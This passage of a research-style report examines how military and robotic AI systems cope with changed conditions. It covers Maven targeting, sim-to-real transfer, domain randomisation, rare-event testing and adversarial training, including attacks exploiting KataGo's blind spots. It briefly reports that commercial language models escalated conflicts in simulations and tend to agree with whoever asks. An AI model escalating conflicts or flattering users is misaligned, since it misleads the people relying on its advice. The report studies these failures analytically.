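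In the war with Iran, the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* By day 38 the total had passed 13,000, but Steckler judges that the strikes had not brought strategic success. Manson makes a similar point about the will to fight, which the United States misjudged in Afghanistan before its withdrawal in 2021.

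US forces tried to measure the will to fight in Ukraine by using Maven to analyse the mood of local social media posts. Such tools are also subject to distribution shift. Probasco and colleagues warn against using software designed for a single dialect of Arabic to judge social movements across the Middle East. Developers can simulate as many air combat engagements as they want, but they can't learn a population's will to fight by simulating it, because the programmers set that will themselves.

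### Retraining against a changing enemy

Many developers accept that these systems fail in new conditions but expect to repair them quickly. The 2017 trial supports this expectation, since Maven's accuracy rose from about 60% to 80% in just over a week after a few software updates. In Ukraine, detection scores also recovered after suppliers retrained their algorithms on images of Russian tanks.

Accounts differ on how long the recovery took. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the military had algorithms retrained overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery "took time". Kraus writes that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps resolved early technical difficulties and was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine by May 2022. Individual algorithms may therefore have improved overnight while the whole system took more than two months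 to become useful.

Collecting images of new equipment or camouflage can take longer than labelling them. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At one minute per image, 20 people could label them in a little over eight hours. Images of the column outside Kyiv were easy to collect because many tanks were in the open and Russia wasn't shooting down American satellites.

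The value of retraining depends on how often the enemy changes something. Suppose a recogniser is right 60% of the time on familiar targets, drops to 30% after a change, and takes two weeks to retrain. If the enemy makes a change every 20 weeks, average accuracy is 57%. If it makes one every four weeks, the average is 45%, and if it makes one every two weeks, accuracy stays at 30%. Each change also takes effort, so a real enemy may not keep up the fastest pace.

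An average also doesn't show when the mistakes happen. Adm. Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, has said that enough autonomous systems could hold off a Chinese invasion of Taiwan for a month. If Maven took as long to become useful there as it did in Ukraine, it would not be ready within that month.

The Pentagon has tried to avoid this delay by collecting data in advance. In 2023 it began a large effort to gather images of Chinese ships, and in 2025 officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a drone boat with only one camera, ocean spray on the lens can make the algorithm lose track of a ship. She also reports that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones intended for such a war, though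 late deliveries and disputes between suppliers were partly responsible.

Some officials would accept more errors at sea, on the grounds that a missed shot there hits water, while in a city it may hit civilians. Accepting more errors makes a weak recogniser easier to use but no more accurate, and US forces' ships would still be at risk.

Vasankari proposes that allied countries use federated learning to share what their systems learn without sharing secret recordings. Each country trains a common model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central computer, which combines them. A recogniser could then learn from both Finnish winters and Mediterranean summers. Sharing cannot, however, supply images of a weapon that none of the allies has seen.

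### General-purpose models

The other hope is that a broad enough model won't need retraining. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very wide range of text and images and can also reason about context. For example, a general-purpose model might detect the tracks leading to a tank that a narrow recogniser might miss under a pile of hay.

A drone that can find its own way and its own targets would be valuable because it doesn't depend on a radio link. War on the Rocks published an argument for moving rapidly to such systems because current ones fail when the enemy cuts their links. This explains why armies want autonomous drones, but it doesn't show that the drones will recognise unfamiliar targets. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official quoted by TechSpot, thinks the United States needs to use AI in its military to stay competitive, but says it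 is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably.

GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* concludes that general-purpose models can make complex decisions in context but have not yet been shown to work reliably in variable conditions, and that they are too slow for many drone tasks. The best ones also need far more memory than a small drone can carry. A drone could use a model on a distant computer, but it would then need a link that the enemy can jam.

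GovAI estimates that systems as capable as today's best models won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. The estimate covers only whether the hardware can hold the model, so speed and reliability could cause further delay. Steckler, a research scholar at GovAI, adds that the best object detectors for small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. But AI has been improving quickly, and GovAI advises the US military to prepare for rapid gains while continuing to train large numbers of human pilots.

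General-purpose models may help less with command than with recognition. Their training data includes a great deal of military history, but thousands of books about the same few wars still provide only a few separate examples of war. Vasankari reports that large commercial models have tended to escalate conflicts in simulations, and Manson says that they tend to agree with the person asking. Vasankari suggests that headquarters should record the information behind each plan so that developers can train military models on it, but warns that a model trained this way would drift towards one style of thinking. An enemy who had studied that style could plan around it.

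Armies could measure whether general-purpose models recognise disguised equipment better than narrow ones by testing both on camouflage that appeared after their training ended. GovAI recommends that the Pentagon develop tests of autonomous systems under harsh, realistic conditions. But according to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*, the Pentagon has sharply cut back its agency-wide efforts to test and evaluate major weapons systems.

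## Trials of simulation and domain randomisation

When real examples are too rare, dangerous or expensive to collect, developers often generate artificial ones in a simulator, a program that calculates how a robot's surroundings would respond to each action and what its sensors would report. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, reports that recording about 130,000 demonstrations for the robot model RT-1 took 13 robots and 17 months. A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, without damage from falls. The survey describes a 2022 project in which a four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes of such training, and the controller also worked on the physical robot.

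Controllers often perform worse in the physical world than in the simulator, a drop called the sim-to-real gap. Real motors respond late, real surfaces slip in ways the simulator doesn't calculate, and real cameras produce images that differ from simulated ones. The controller therefore faces changed dynamics and a covariate shift at the same time. Touch is especially hard to simulate because contact forces change very quickly and depend on tiny surface details missing from the robot's computer model.

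Some simulator errors are wrong numbers, such as a mass that is 5% too low, which engineers can measure and correct. Others are structural. If a simulator leaves out motor delay, no choice of mass or friction will make it realistic. In a 2019 project that He and Xu describe, researchers replaced a simulator's formula for motors with a network fitted to measurements of real motors. Controllers trained in the improved simulator worked on a real four-legged robot without further training, and could get it back on its feet after a fall.

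### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means training in many simulated worlds whose properties vary at random. If the variety is great enough, the real world may be no stranger to the controller than another simulated one. The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw simulator settings ξ, such as mass, friction and lighting, from ranges the developers have chosen.
2. Run the controller with these settings and record its total reward.
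3. After many draws, adjust the controller's parameters θ in the direction that raises the average reward.
4. Return to step 1 with the adjusted controller.

Training thus searches for the θ that maximises E[R(θ, ξ)], the expected reward R over the developers' distribution of settings. In *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which adds extra limbs to a humanoid robot, the simulator draws new values for most settings at the start of each practice run. The settings include a delay of 0 to 20 milliseconds before each action and random errors in the joint angles the robot senses.

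Suppose a developer wants to train a network to keep a drone hovering. If every simulated drone weighs 1 kg, the network can learn to produce a constant lift of 9.8 newtons, which exactly balances the weight. A real drone of 1.3 kg needs 12.7 newtons, so it would accelerate downwards at 2.3 m/s². If the simulator instead picks each drone's mass at random between 0.8 and 1.2 kg, constant lift no longer gets a good reward. The network has to infer the mass from how the drone responds to its recent commands.

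The 1.3 kg drone is still outside the training range. One network might set the lift equal to whatever weight it infers, which would also work at 1.3 kg. Another might do the same but cap the lift at 11.8 newtons, the weight of the heaviest drone in training. With that network, the real drone would sink 1.5 metres in the first two seconds. Both networks hover equally well at every mass from 0.8 to 1.2 kg, so the training reward doesn't favour the one that works. Randomisation can therefore help beyond its range by ruling out solutions such as constant lift, but it doesn't guarantee success there.

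Theory gives little assurance that a policy will transfer, even when real conditions fall inside the randomised range. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that every bound it found on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomisation assumes a finite set of possible actions. Those bounds don't cover a drone, because its lift varies continuously.

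### Choosing the range

The developer could widen the range until it was sure to include the real drone, but this has a drawback. Suppose someone launches the drone by releasing it in mid-air. The network must set its first lift before it has any data on how the drone responds. If training penalises the squared error in lift, the best first lift equals the average weight over the range. The table shows how this would affect the 1.3 kg drone.

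| Range of mass in training (kg) | First lift (newtons) | Initial acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 9.8 | 2.3 downwards |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 11.8 | 0.8 downwards |
| 0.5 to 3.0 | 17.2 | 3.4 upwards |

Training on the widest range of simulated conditions gives the real drone a worse start than training on the narrowest, even though only the widest range includes the real drone. A controller with a memory of recent motion will soon correct the error, while one without memory has to keep using actions that are a compromise across the whole range. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot with a separate network that estimated hidden properties of the robot's situation from its recent movements, which let the robot adapt within a fraction of a second.

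The average reward can also hide failures at the edges of the range. A controller that crashes only with the heaviest 5% of drones loses little reward on average. Some methods therefore maximise the average reward over only the worst draws, such as the worst tenth. He and Xu judge that this caution is worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure is expensive, but otherwise lowers performance unnecessarily.

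Automatic domain randomisation widens the range as the controller improves. Training might begin with drones of exactly 1 kg and extend to between 0.95 and 1.05 kg once the controller hovers reliably. Each limit then moves outwards whenever the controller flies drones at that limit well enough. The network therefore learns the easy cases before it trains on the hardest ones. But the procedure doesn't detect when the range has reached the real drone's mass, and it varies only the properties the developers listed.

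Recordings from the real robot can help set the range. One method in the survey adjusts the distribution of settings until simulated movements match the recorded ones. In DrEureka, a 2024 system, a language model chose both the reward and the ranges, and the results matched those of human designers. Most developers still find their ranges by trial and error.

### From synthetic images to drone racing

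Tobin and colleagues introduced the visual form of the method in 2017. They trained a network to locate objects using only synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. According to He and Xu, it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. In 2018, another team varied mass, friction and delays in simulation, and the resulting controller could push objects with a real robot. But researchers working with a four-legged robot that year found that randomising the dynamics wasn't enough. They first had to model the motors better, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

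OpenAI used domain randomisation in simulation to train a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to turn objects in its fingers. In 2019, OpenAI extended this skill to a physical Rubik's Cube by automatically widening the ranges over which the simulation's parameters varied.

The racing drone Swift is another famous success of training in simulation, but its developers chose not to randomise the dynamics. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A pilot only as skilled as those champions would win at least that many about 21% of the time, so the wins alone don't prove that Swift was better, though it also set the fastest race time by half a second.

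Swift first trained in simulation for 50 minutes on a single workstation. Kaufmann and colleagues then flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds and measured how its motion and its position estimates differed from the simulator's predictions. They added these differences to the simulator and trained the controller further. In effect, they fitted the simulator more closely to one drone on one track instead of preparing the controller for many possible drones.

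Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift, in simulation, with a controller trained by domain randomisation. That controller completed the course under idealised conditions, but couldn't finish a single lap once the simulator included either realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors. They acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. When they gave Swift's competitors the same model of sensor errors, the competitors got further around the track, but only Swift completed it reliably. Racing also leaves very little room for the cautious flying that would suit a range of possible drones, so this is weak evidence against randomisation for slower tasks.

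Fitting a simulator to real conditions works when those conditions recur. The race took place on the same track as the measurements, and Swift's vision system relies on the track looking as it did in training, so a change of lighting could make it fail. If the next crash or battle will be unlike the previous ones, nobody can collect fifty seconds of measurements from it in advance.

### Physical results in 2025 and 2026

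Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, trained a humanoid robot to walk and handle objects without any demonstrations from a physical robot. They photographed real scenes with a smartphone and rebuilt them in a simulator, where a person guided the simulated robot through 15 demonstrations of each of three tasks. Software then created variations by moving the objects and adjusting the robot's path so that its hand kept the same position relative to each object. It ran each variation under simulated physics. If the robot stopped slightly short of a table, the software could move the table and try again. The researchers kept only the successful runs, which gave them 4,800 demonstrations.

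On a real robot, the simulation-trained controller completed 66.7% of its tasks on average, 20 percentage points more than the same model trained on real demonstrations of matching layouts. Across five kinds of changed conditions, simulation raised success from 23% to 69%, but in this comparison the simulated training set was also much larger, with 800 demonstrations against 100 real ones. Generating a demonstration was only 1.8 times as fast as recording a real one, so equal collection time would have produced about 180 simulated demonstrations for every 100 real ones. The figures therefore don't separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity, although a developer may care little about the difference if generating the demonstrations is mostly automated.

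By contrast, simulation did worse than real data in SplatSim, a 2025 project that He and Xu describe. Its simulator produced images from detailed reconstructions of real scenes. Robots trained on these images succeeded in 86.25% of real trials, compared with 97.5% for robots trained on real data. Both projects started from a scan of the real scene, so their results give little evidence of how a robot would perform somewhere its developers have never seen.

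*VLK* (2026) measured the effect of visual randomisation more directly. A simulated humanoid had to walk through a laboratory while the lighting and the camera varied. It succeeded in 41% of trials after training without randomisation, 48% after training with varied cameras, 87% with varied lighting and 90% with both. The training and the test varied the same two things, so the gain shows that the controller had learned to cope with the kinds of variation it had practised, but doesn't measure how much of the sim-to-real gap the training closed.

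Published evidence on transfer is also limited, despite the number of papers. He and Xu examined one central claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning. In 145 of them, the experiment isolated the effect of what the researchers had transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replications, so success rates on physical robots nearly always come from one laboratory's own tests.

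### Training on a benchmark's perturbations

LIBERO-Plus (Fei et al.) tested whether training a robot controller on the kinds of change in its benchmark would make the controller more robust. The team generated over 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Overall success on the benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose.

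The difference probably arises because moving the camera doesn't change the correct movement, so recordings of similar movements from many viewpoints can teach a network to allow for the viewpoint. A new starting pose requires a different movement, during which errors can compound. More demonstrations from varied poses might help, but SimpleMemVLA reached 68.4% on changed starting poses using only the standard demonstrations, so model design seems to matter more here than this extra data did.

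The 92.8% was also measured within the randomised range, because the same software produced the training and test variations. It gives little indication of how the robot would handle a kind of change the software can't produce, such as a heavier bottle.

Training in simulation can also improve robustness to changes that were absent from the training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRoboRL*, trained a general-purpose model to plan a robot's task step by step and leave the movements to an existing vision-language-action model. Although the training included none of the LIBERO-Plus perturbations, success on that benchmark rose from 19.2% to 72.2%, with gains for all seven kinds of change. Some of this gain came from correcting an untrained planner that evidently lowered performance. On the related LIBERO-PRO tests, the vision-language-action model succeeded 50% of the time by itself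 but only 18.1% of the time with the untrained planner. With the trained planner it succeeded 71% of the time, so the planner had also learned to improve on the vision-language-action model's performance alone.

### Simulated air combat

In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) tested whether a policy trained on one simulated fighter aircraft could fly others. In beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat, aircraft detect each other by radar and fire missiles from many kilometres away. The policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and decides when to fire. An inner controller, which engineers write separately for each aircraft, turns those changes into throttle and control-surface movements.

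Sun and Tan trained one policy only on the F-16 and another on all five aircraft in the table. Each policy then flew 960 one-against-one engagements with each aircraft against a fixed, scripted opponent. The table gives the percentage won.

| Aircraft | F-16 policy, aircraft's own inner controller | F-16 policy, F-16 inner controller | Five-aircraft policy, aircraft's own inner controller |
|---|---|---|---|
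| F-16 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 65.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 52.9 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 33.5 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 77.1 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 47.1 |

On the four unfamiliar aircraft, the F-16 policy won 45.5% of its engagements when each aircraft had its own inner controllers and 13.2% when it had the F-16's. The win rate fell most on the F/A-18 and F-22, which respond to the F-16's controller settings very differently from an F-16. On the F-15 and F-4N, the policy still won about a quarter of its engagements with the F-16's controllers. The F-22's 80% win rate is partly due to the aircraft itself, since a scripted pilot also won more often in an F-22 than in an F-16.

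The inner controllers reduce the shift before it reaches the learned policy. A command to turn 20 degrees has roughly the same effect in every aircraft, so the policy's tactics remain useful. Engineers can reduce the shift this way for their own side's aircraft, which they can measure, but they cannot control how an enemy's aircraft behaves.

Training on all five aircraft raised the average win rate from 47.0% to 55.3%. It also helped on the F-16, so greater variety doesn't always reduce performance in the familiar case. But the five-aircraft policy still won less than 1% of its engagements in the F/A-18 and F-22 when it used the F-16's inner controller. Sun and Tan could recover only combined results from these older experiments, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

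The tests also used a single scripted opponent, in a simulator that simplifies radar and missiles and does not fully model electronic warfare, weather, terrain or countermeasures. The policy retained useful skill against that opponent when its own aircraft changed, but the experiment did not test it against any other opponent.

A network that imitates existing recordings can also generate artificial data, without simulating any physics. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) summarises a doctoral thesis that tested this on a pop-up attack, in which an aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives at a ground target. A Brazilian Air Force pilot flew the manoeuvre 30 times in an F-16 simulator, and networks learned to predict the pilot's commands. A variational autoencoder, which compresses recordings and generates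 similar ones, then supplied between 7 and 150 extra examples.

The next table shows R², the share of the variation in the pilot's commands that each network explained on held-out flights. The simple network received input from one moment at a time, while the network with memory, a gated recurrent unit, received input from five consecutive moments. Some networks received only seven basic readings, such as altitude and pitch, and others also received velocities and accelerations.

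| Network and inputs | No synthetic flights | 150 synthetic flights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, basic readings | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| With memory, basic readings | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Simple, all readings | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| With memory, all readings | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Dantas and colleagues conclude that synthetic flights help only when the network lacks information about the aircraft's state. When the network has that information, the synthetic flights add a mismatch with the real ones. The one clear gain, a higher R² for the simple network, is doubtful because that network's typical error rose slightly.

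An autoencoder fitted to a few flights can recombine what the pilot did, but it has no physics model with which to predict what the aircraft would do in situations the pilot never entered. All 30 flights also began at the same point, and the networks only predicted commands and never flew the aircraft. The thesis therefore does not show whether synthetic flights would make errors compound more or less. Dantas and colleagues warn that the agents in their separate reinforcement learning experiments may have overfitted to opponents that didn't adapt.

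### Producing rare events on purpose

In a simulator that copies ordinary traffic, crashes are as rare as they are on real roads. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, therefore trained the simulated traffic to be dangerous at selected times. The surrounding cars mostly drive as people do, but occasionally one cuts in or brakes when doing so could cause a crash.

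Simply counting crashes in such traffic would make the car under test look far too dangerous. The researchers correct for this with importance sampling, which gives a crash less weight the more the simulator has raised the probability of the events in that test:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all tests that end in a crash.

Here n is the number of tests, x is everything that happened in a test, P(x) is its probability in normal traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic. Suppose a dangerous cut-in normally happens on one trip in a million and causes a crash half the time. The simulator makes it happen on one trip in 100, so 10,000 simulated trips will produce about 100 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimated rate is 50 × (1/10,000) ÷ 10,000, or one crash in two million trips, which matches the true rate. Ordinary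 simulation would need about two million trips to produce one crash.

The difficult part is learning when to make a dangerous move. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed even at the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, because nearly every moment it learned from was irrelevant to a crash. Dense reinforcement learning keeps only the moments when a crash could soon follow and joins them as if they were consecutive. This removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned the task. The method applies the variance argument in Liu and Feng's theorem.

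Feng and colleagues simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway. They needed about 190 million ordinary tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, but only 91,000 with the trained traffic. Crashes occurred about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in normal traffic, and after weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those from ordinary simulation.

Another version of the method learned from the traffic it was generating at the time. It caused more and more crashes during training, yet its weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. A search that finds plenty of crashes can therefore still miss much of the risk, perhaps because it keeps repeating the kinds of crash it has already found.

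The researchers also tested a real car on two tracks while its software received simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. The accuracy of the estimates still depends on P, the model of normal traffic. If cut-ins are three times as common on real roads as in the model, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be a third of the true rate, however many tests the researchers run. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* says that the data behind one track's simulations come from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, where drivers may behave differently from those in Phoenix or Mumbai.

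Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, use a related method to study heatwaves. They start 400 runs of a physics-based climate model in early July. At set times, a learned weather model forecasts how hot each run will become around the start of August. The program copies the runs with the hottest forecasts, ends the others, and tracks the probabilities so that it can correct for this selection afterwards.

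The 400 runs gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves expected once in 50,000 years. Without copying, the same number of runs gave accurate frequencies only for heatwaves expected at least once in about 50 years. For heatwaves expected once in 10,000 years, the method was more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation by most measures, though for France the gain in precision was only 10 to 25 times.

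When the researchers used the learned weather model to simulate summers directly, it got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves expected about once a decade. But its forecasts could still be used to identify which runs of the physics-based model were heading towards extreme heat. Because the physics-based model produced the heatwaves, errors in the learned forecasts made the search less efficient without biasing the result. An older version of the method, which scored runs by their current temperature, found almost no heatwaves hotter than a once-in-a-century one, which falsely suggested that hotter ones were impossible.

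Lancelin and colleagues suggest training learned weather models on such simulated extremes, which might fill the kind of gap that the hurricane experiment created by deleting the strongest storms. They checked the frequencies of these extremes against 50,000 ordinary runs of the same climate model, but did not study how well that model's extremes match real ones.

### What a simulator leaves out

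A simulator contains only the variation that its makers put in or that follows from its rules. With importance sampling, if the traffic model gives an event zero probability, a crash involving that event would add nothing to the estimated crash rate, even if the simulator produced one. The tests by Feng and colleagues vary the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. They leave out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks, and Waymo's cars have had trouble with floods, closed lanes and a city-wide power cut. Feng and colleagues expect that researchers could add factors such as weather by collecting more data, but they would first have to realise that a factor matters.

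A simulator based on physical laws can produce events that its programmers never listed, as when a climate model generates a heatwave hotter than any on record. An opponent's choices don't follow from physical laws in the same way. The designers of the system that failed to detect eight Marines could have randomised the Marines' height, posture, clothing and lighting in a simulator. They could easily have added a moving cardboard box once someone had used that trick, but to include it beforehand they would have had to think of it.

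A system trained in a perfect simulator can still be vulnerable to some tactics. KataGo trained under the exact rules of Go, so it had no sim-to-real gap, but self-play didn't prepare it for the cyclic attack. Developers can look for such tactics by training an opponent in the simulator to find them. But the opponent can only find tactics that the simulator allows, so if every simulated drone steers by radio, it can't discover steering by fibre-optic cable.

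## Trials of adversarial training

Domain randomisation draws training conditions at random, so a system may seldom practise in the conditions it handles worst. Adversarial training searches for those conditions and trains on them. For a classifier, the aim is to find the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an input with the label y, δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the developers allow. The loss L grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The inner maximum finds the most damaging allowed change to each input, and the outer minimum makes the classifier as accurate as possible on those changed inputs.

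Suppose a classifier calls an image a tank when the score 3a − 2b is positive, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels. If Δ allows a change of up to 0.1 in each pixel, the worst change lowers a by 0.1 and raises b by 0.1, which cuts the score by 0.5. For a real network, one training round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, calculate which small changes in the pixels would raise the loss, make them, and repeat a few times without leaving Δ.
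3. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the changed images, with their original labels.

For a controller, the aim is to achieve

max over θ of min over ψ of J(θ, ψ),

where J is the controller's expected total reward and ψ stands for an opponent that controls part of the surroundings, such as the wind or another car. Developers freeze the opponent while the controller practises, then freeze the controller while the opponent practises for the opposite reward, and repeat. A widely used version is called robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL.

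Like domain randomisation, both methods prepare a system only for the changes its developers allow.

### The extra data that robustness needs

A classifier can need far more examples to resist an attacker than to do well on ordinary inputs. Suppose a radar image has 10,000 measurements. Each one averages +1 for one type of vehicle and −1 for the other, but noise with a standard deviation of 5 nearly hides the difference. The classifier has to learn which sign goes with which vehicle. It reverses the signs of the measurements in the second vehicle's examples, then sets each weight to the average of that measurement over all its training examples.

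When a classifier is trained on a single example, each of its 10,000 weights is mostly noise. The errors in the weights largely cancel out on a new image, so the classifier mislabels fewer than one image in 10,000. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.5, a tenth of the measurement noise, the classifier mislabels almost every image. The attacker shifts each measurement in the direction that its weight counts against the correct label, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. The classifier needs about ten training examples to bring its error under attack below 1%.

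This gap varies with the problem, but it can matter a great deal to someone with 40 recorded engagements. Adversarial training doesn't supply the missing examples, because each altered image is made from one already in the set.

A simulator can supply more practice for controllers, which mainly takes computing time. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues trained controllers to fly a simulated drone with a two-metre wingspan around a figure of eight in strong wind. For some controllers, an opponent altered the aerodynamic forces on the drone, while for others the forces varied at random within the same limits. Each training round gave the controller about 11 minutes of simulated flight.

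The researchers then tested all the controllers against an opponent that had trained against a different controller. The table gives averages over four controllers of each kind, each flown 1,000 times.

| Training | Rounds | Average distance from path (m) | Largest distance from path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| Opponent | 100 | 5.8 | 10.9 |
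| Opponent | 500 | 4.2 | 6.5 |

The controllers trained against an opponent performed worst after 100 rounds, behind those trained with random changes, but best after 500. Marquis and colleagues think the shorter training probably ended before the controllers had settled on a good strategy, because their opponent kept changing too.

### Three defences for KataGo

Robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because KataGo is already far stronger than people, its opponents can only place stones or pass, and self-play supplies as many games as the developers can pay for. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the cyclic attack, in which a weak adversary surrounds and captures a ring of KataGo's stones.

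KataGo's developers provided the first defence. From December 2022, they used hand-written positions with rings to start 0.08% of its self-play games, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest ordinary self-play. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

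The third defence used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge a large ring, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of this type from scratch. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans when it searches 32,768 positions, or visits, per move.

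All three defended programs lost to new or adapted adversaries. The last column of the table compares the computing power used for each adversary with that used for the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attack's wins (%) | Attack's computing (% of program's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
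| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| After nine rounds | Separate new adversary | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| After nine rounds | Separate new adversary | 4,096 | 4 | 5 |
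| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5 | 393 |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network becomes superhuman at 64 visits, so even the attacks that worked only at low visit counts beat a superhuman program. The percentages for the vision transformer are high because its own training was short.

The percentages for KataGo understate how much compute the attacks took relative to the defence, because KataGo's total includes the compute used to learn Go. The nine rounds added about 6,600 processor-days to the original network's 21,700. The separate new adversary took 1,400, about a fifth of what the defence had added. Adapting an old attack took even less. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took about 3,700 processor-days in all, but nearly 3,400 of those had gone into the earlier adversary it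 started from.

The nine rounds also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended original won 66% of its games against the final defended network.

### The gift attack and variants of the ring

The researchers found the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, while attacking the December 2023 network. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. But Go forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that the recapture would do this. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo's network had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. But the rule rarely affects the result of a normal game, so self-play does little to train the network to recognize when it does.

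All the adversaries in the nine rounds, by contrast, used rings. KataGo learned to beat each one more than 95% of the time with 256 visits, yet the next adversary could usually win with a ring of a different size, in a different place, or with a different group of stones inside it. These positions look much alike to a person. KataGo evidently learned something narrower than the one idea that defends against them all, which is to capture the group inside the ring before losing the ring.

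Training does not push an adversary to explore further once it has a winning version of the attack, so the defender may encounter only a small part of the class of ring positions in each round. If ring positions differed in ten independent ways, with two options for each, there would be 1,024 kinds. Nine adversaries that each specialised in one kind would cover less than 1% of them. The defender could still resist the rest if it generalised between kinds, as a person does, but more rounds of the same training might not teach it to do so.

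The vision transformer also lost to attacks that use rings of stones, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. This is a guess, because they didn't test another training method on Go.

Later work on network design has produced stronger Go programs but less evidence about their resistance to attacks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer against the cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe that design as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. The KataGo project has since released transformer networks, and AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That is an improvement in ordinary play, where KataGo was already strong.

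In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). His first win came with a two-stone handicap in his favor (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*), so it is weak evidence about whether KataGo still has exploitable blind spots.

### Driving agents and unfamiliar attackers

Adversarial training has brought wider benefits in simulated driving. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which trains a driving agent together with an attacker that controls another car in scenes from recorded traffic. The attacker starts as a network that imitates normal driving and proposes several paths for its car. ADV-0 then quickly estimates the reward Ĵ that the driving agent would earn against each path, and picks a path with probability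 proportional to exp(−Ĵ/τ).

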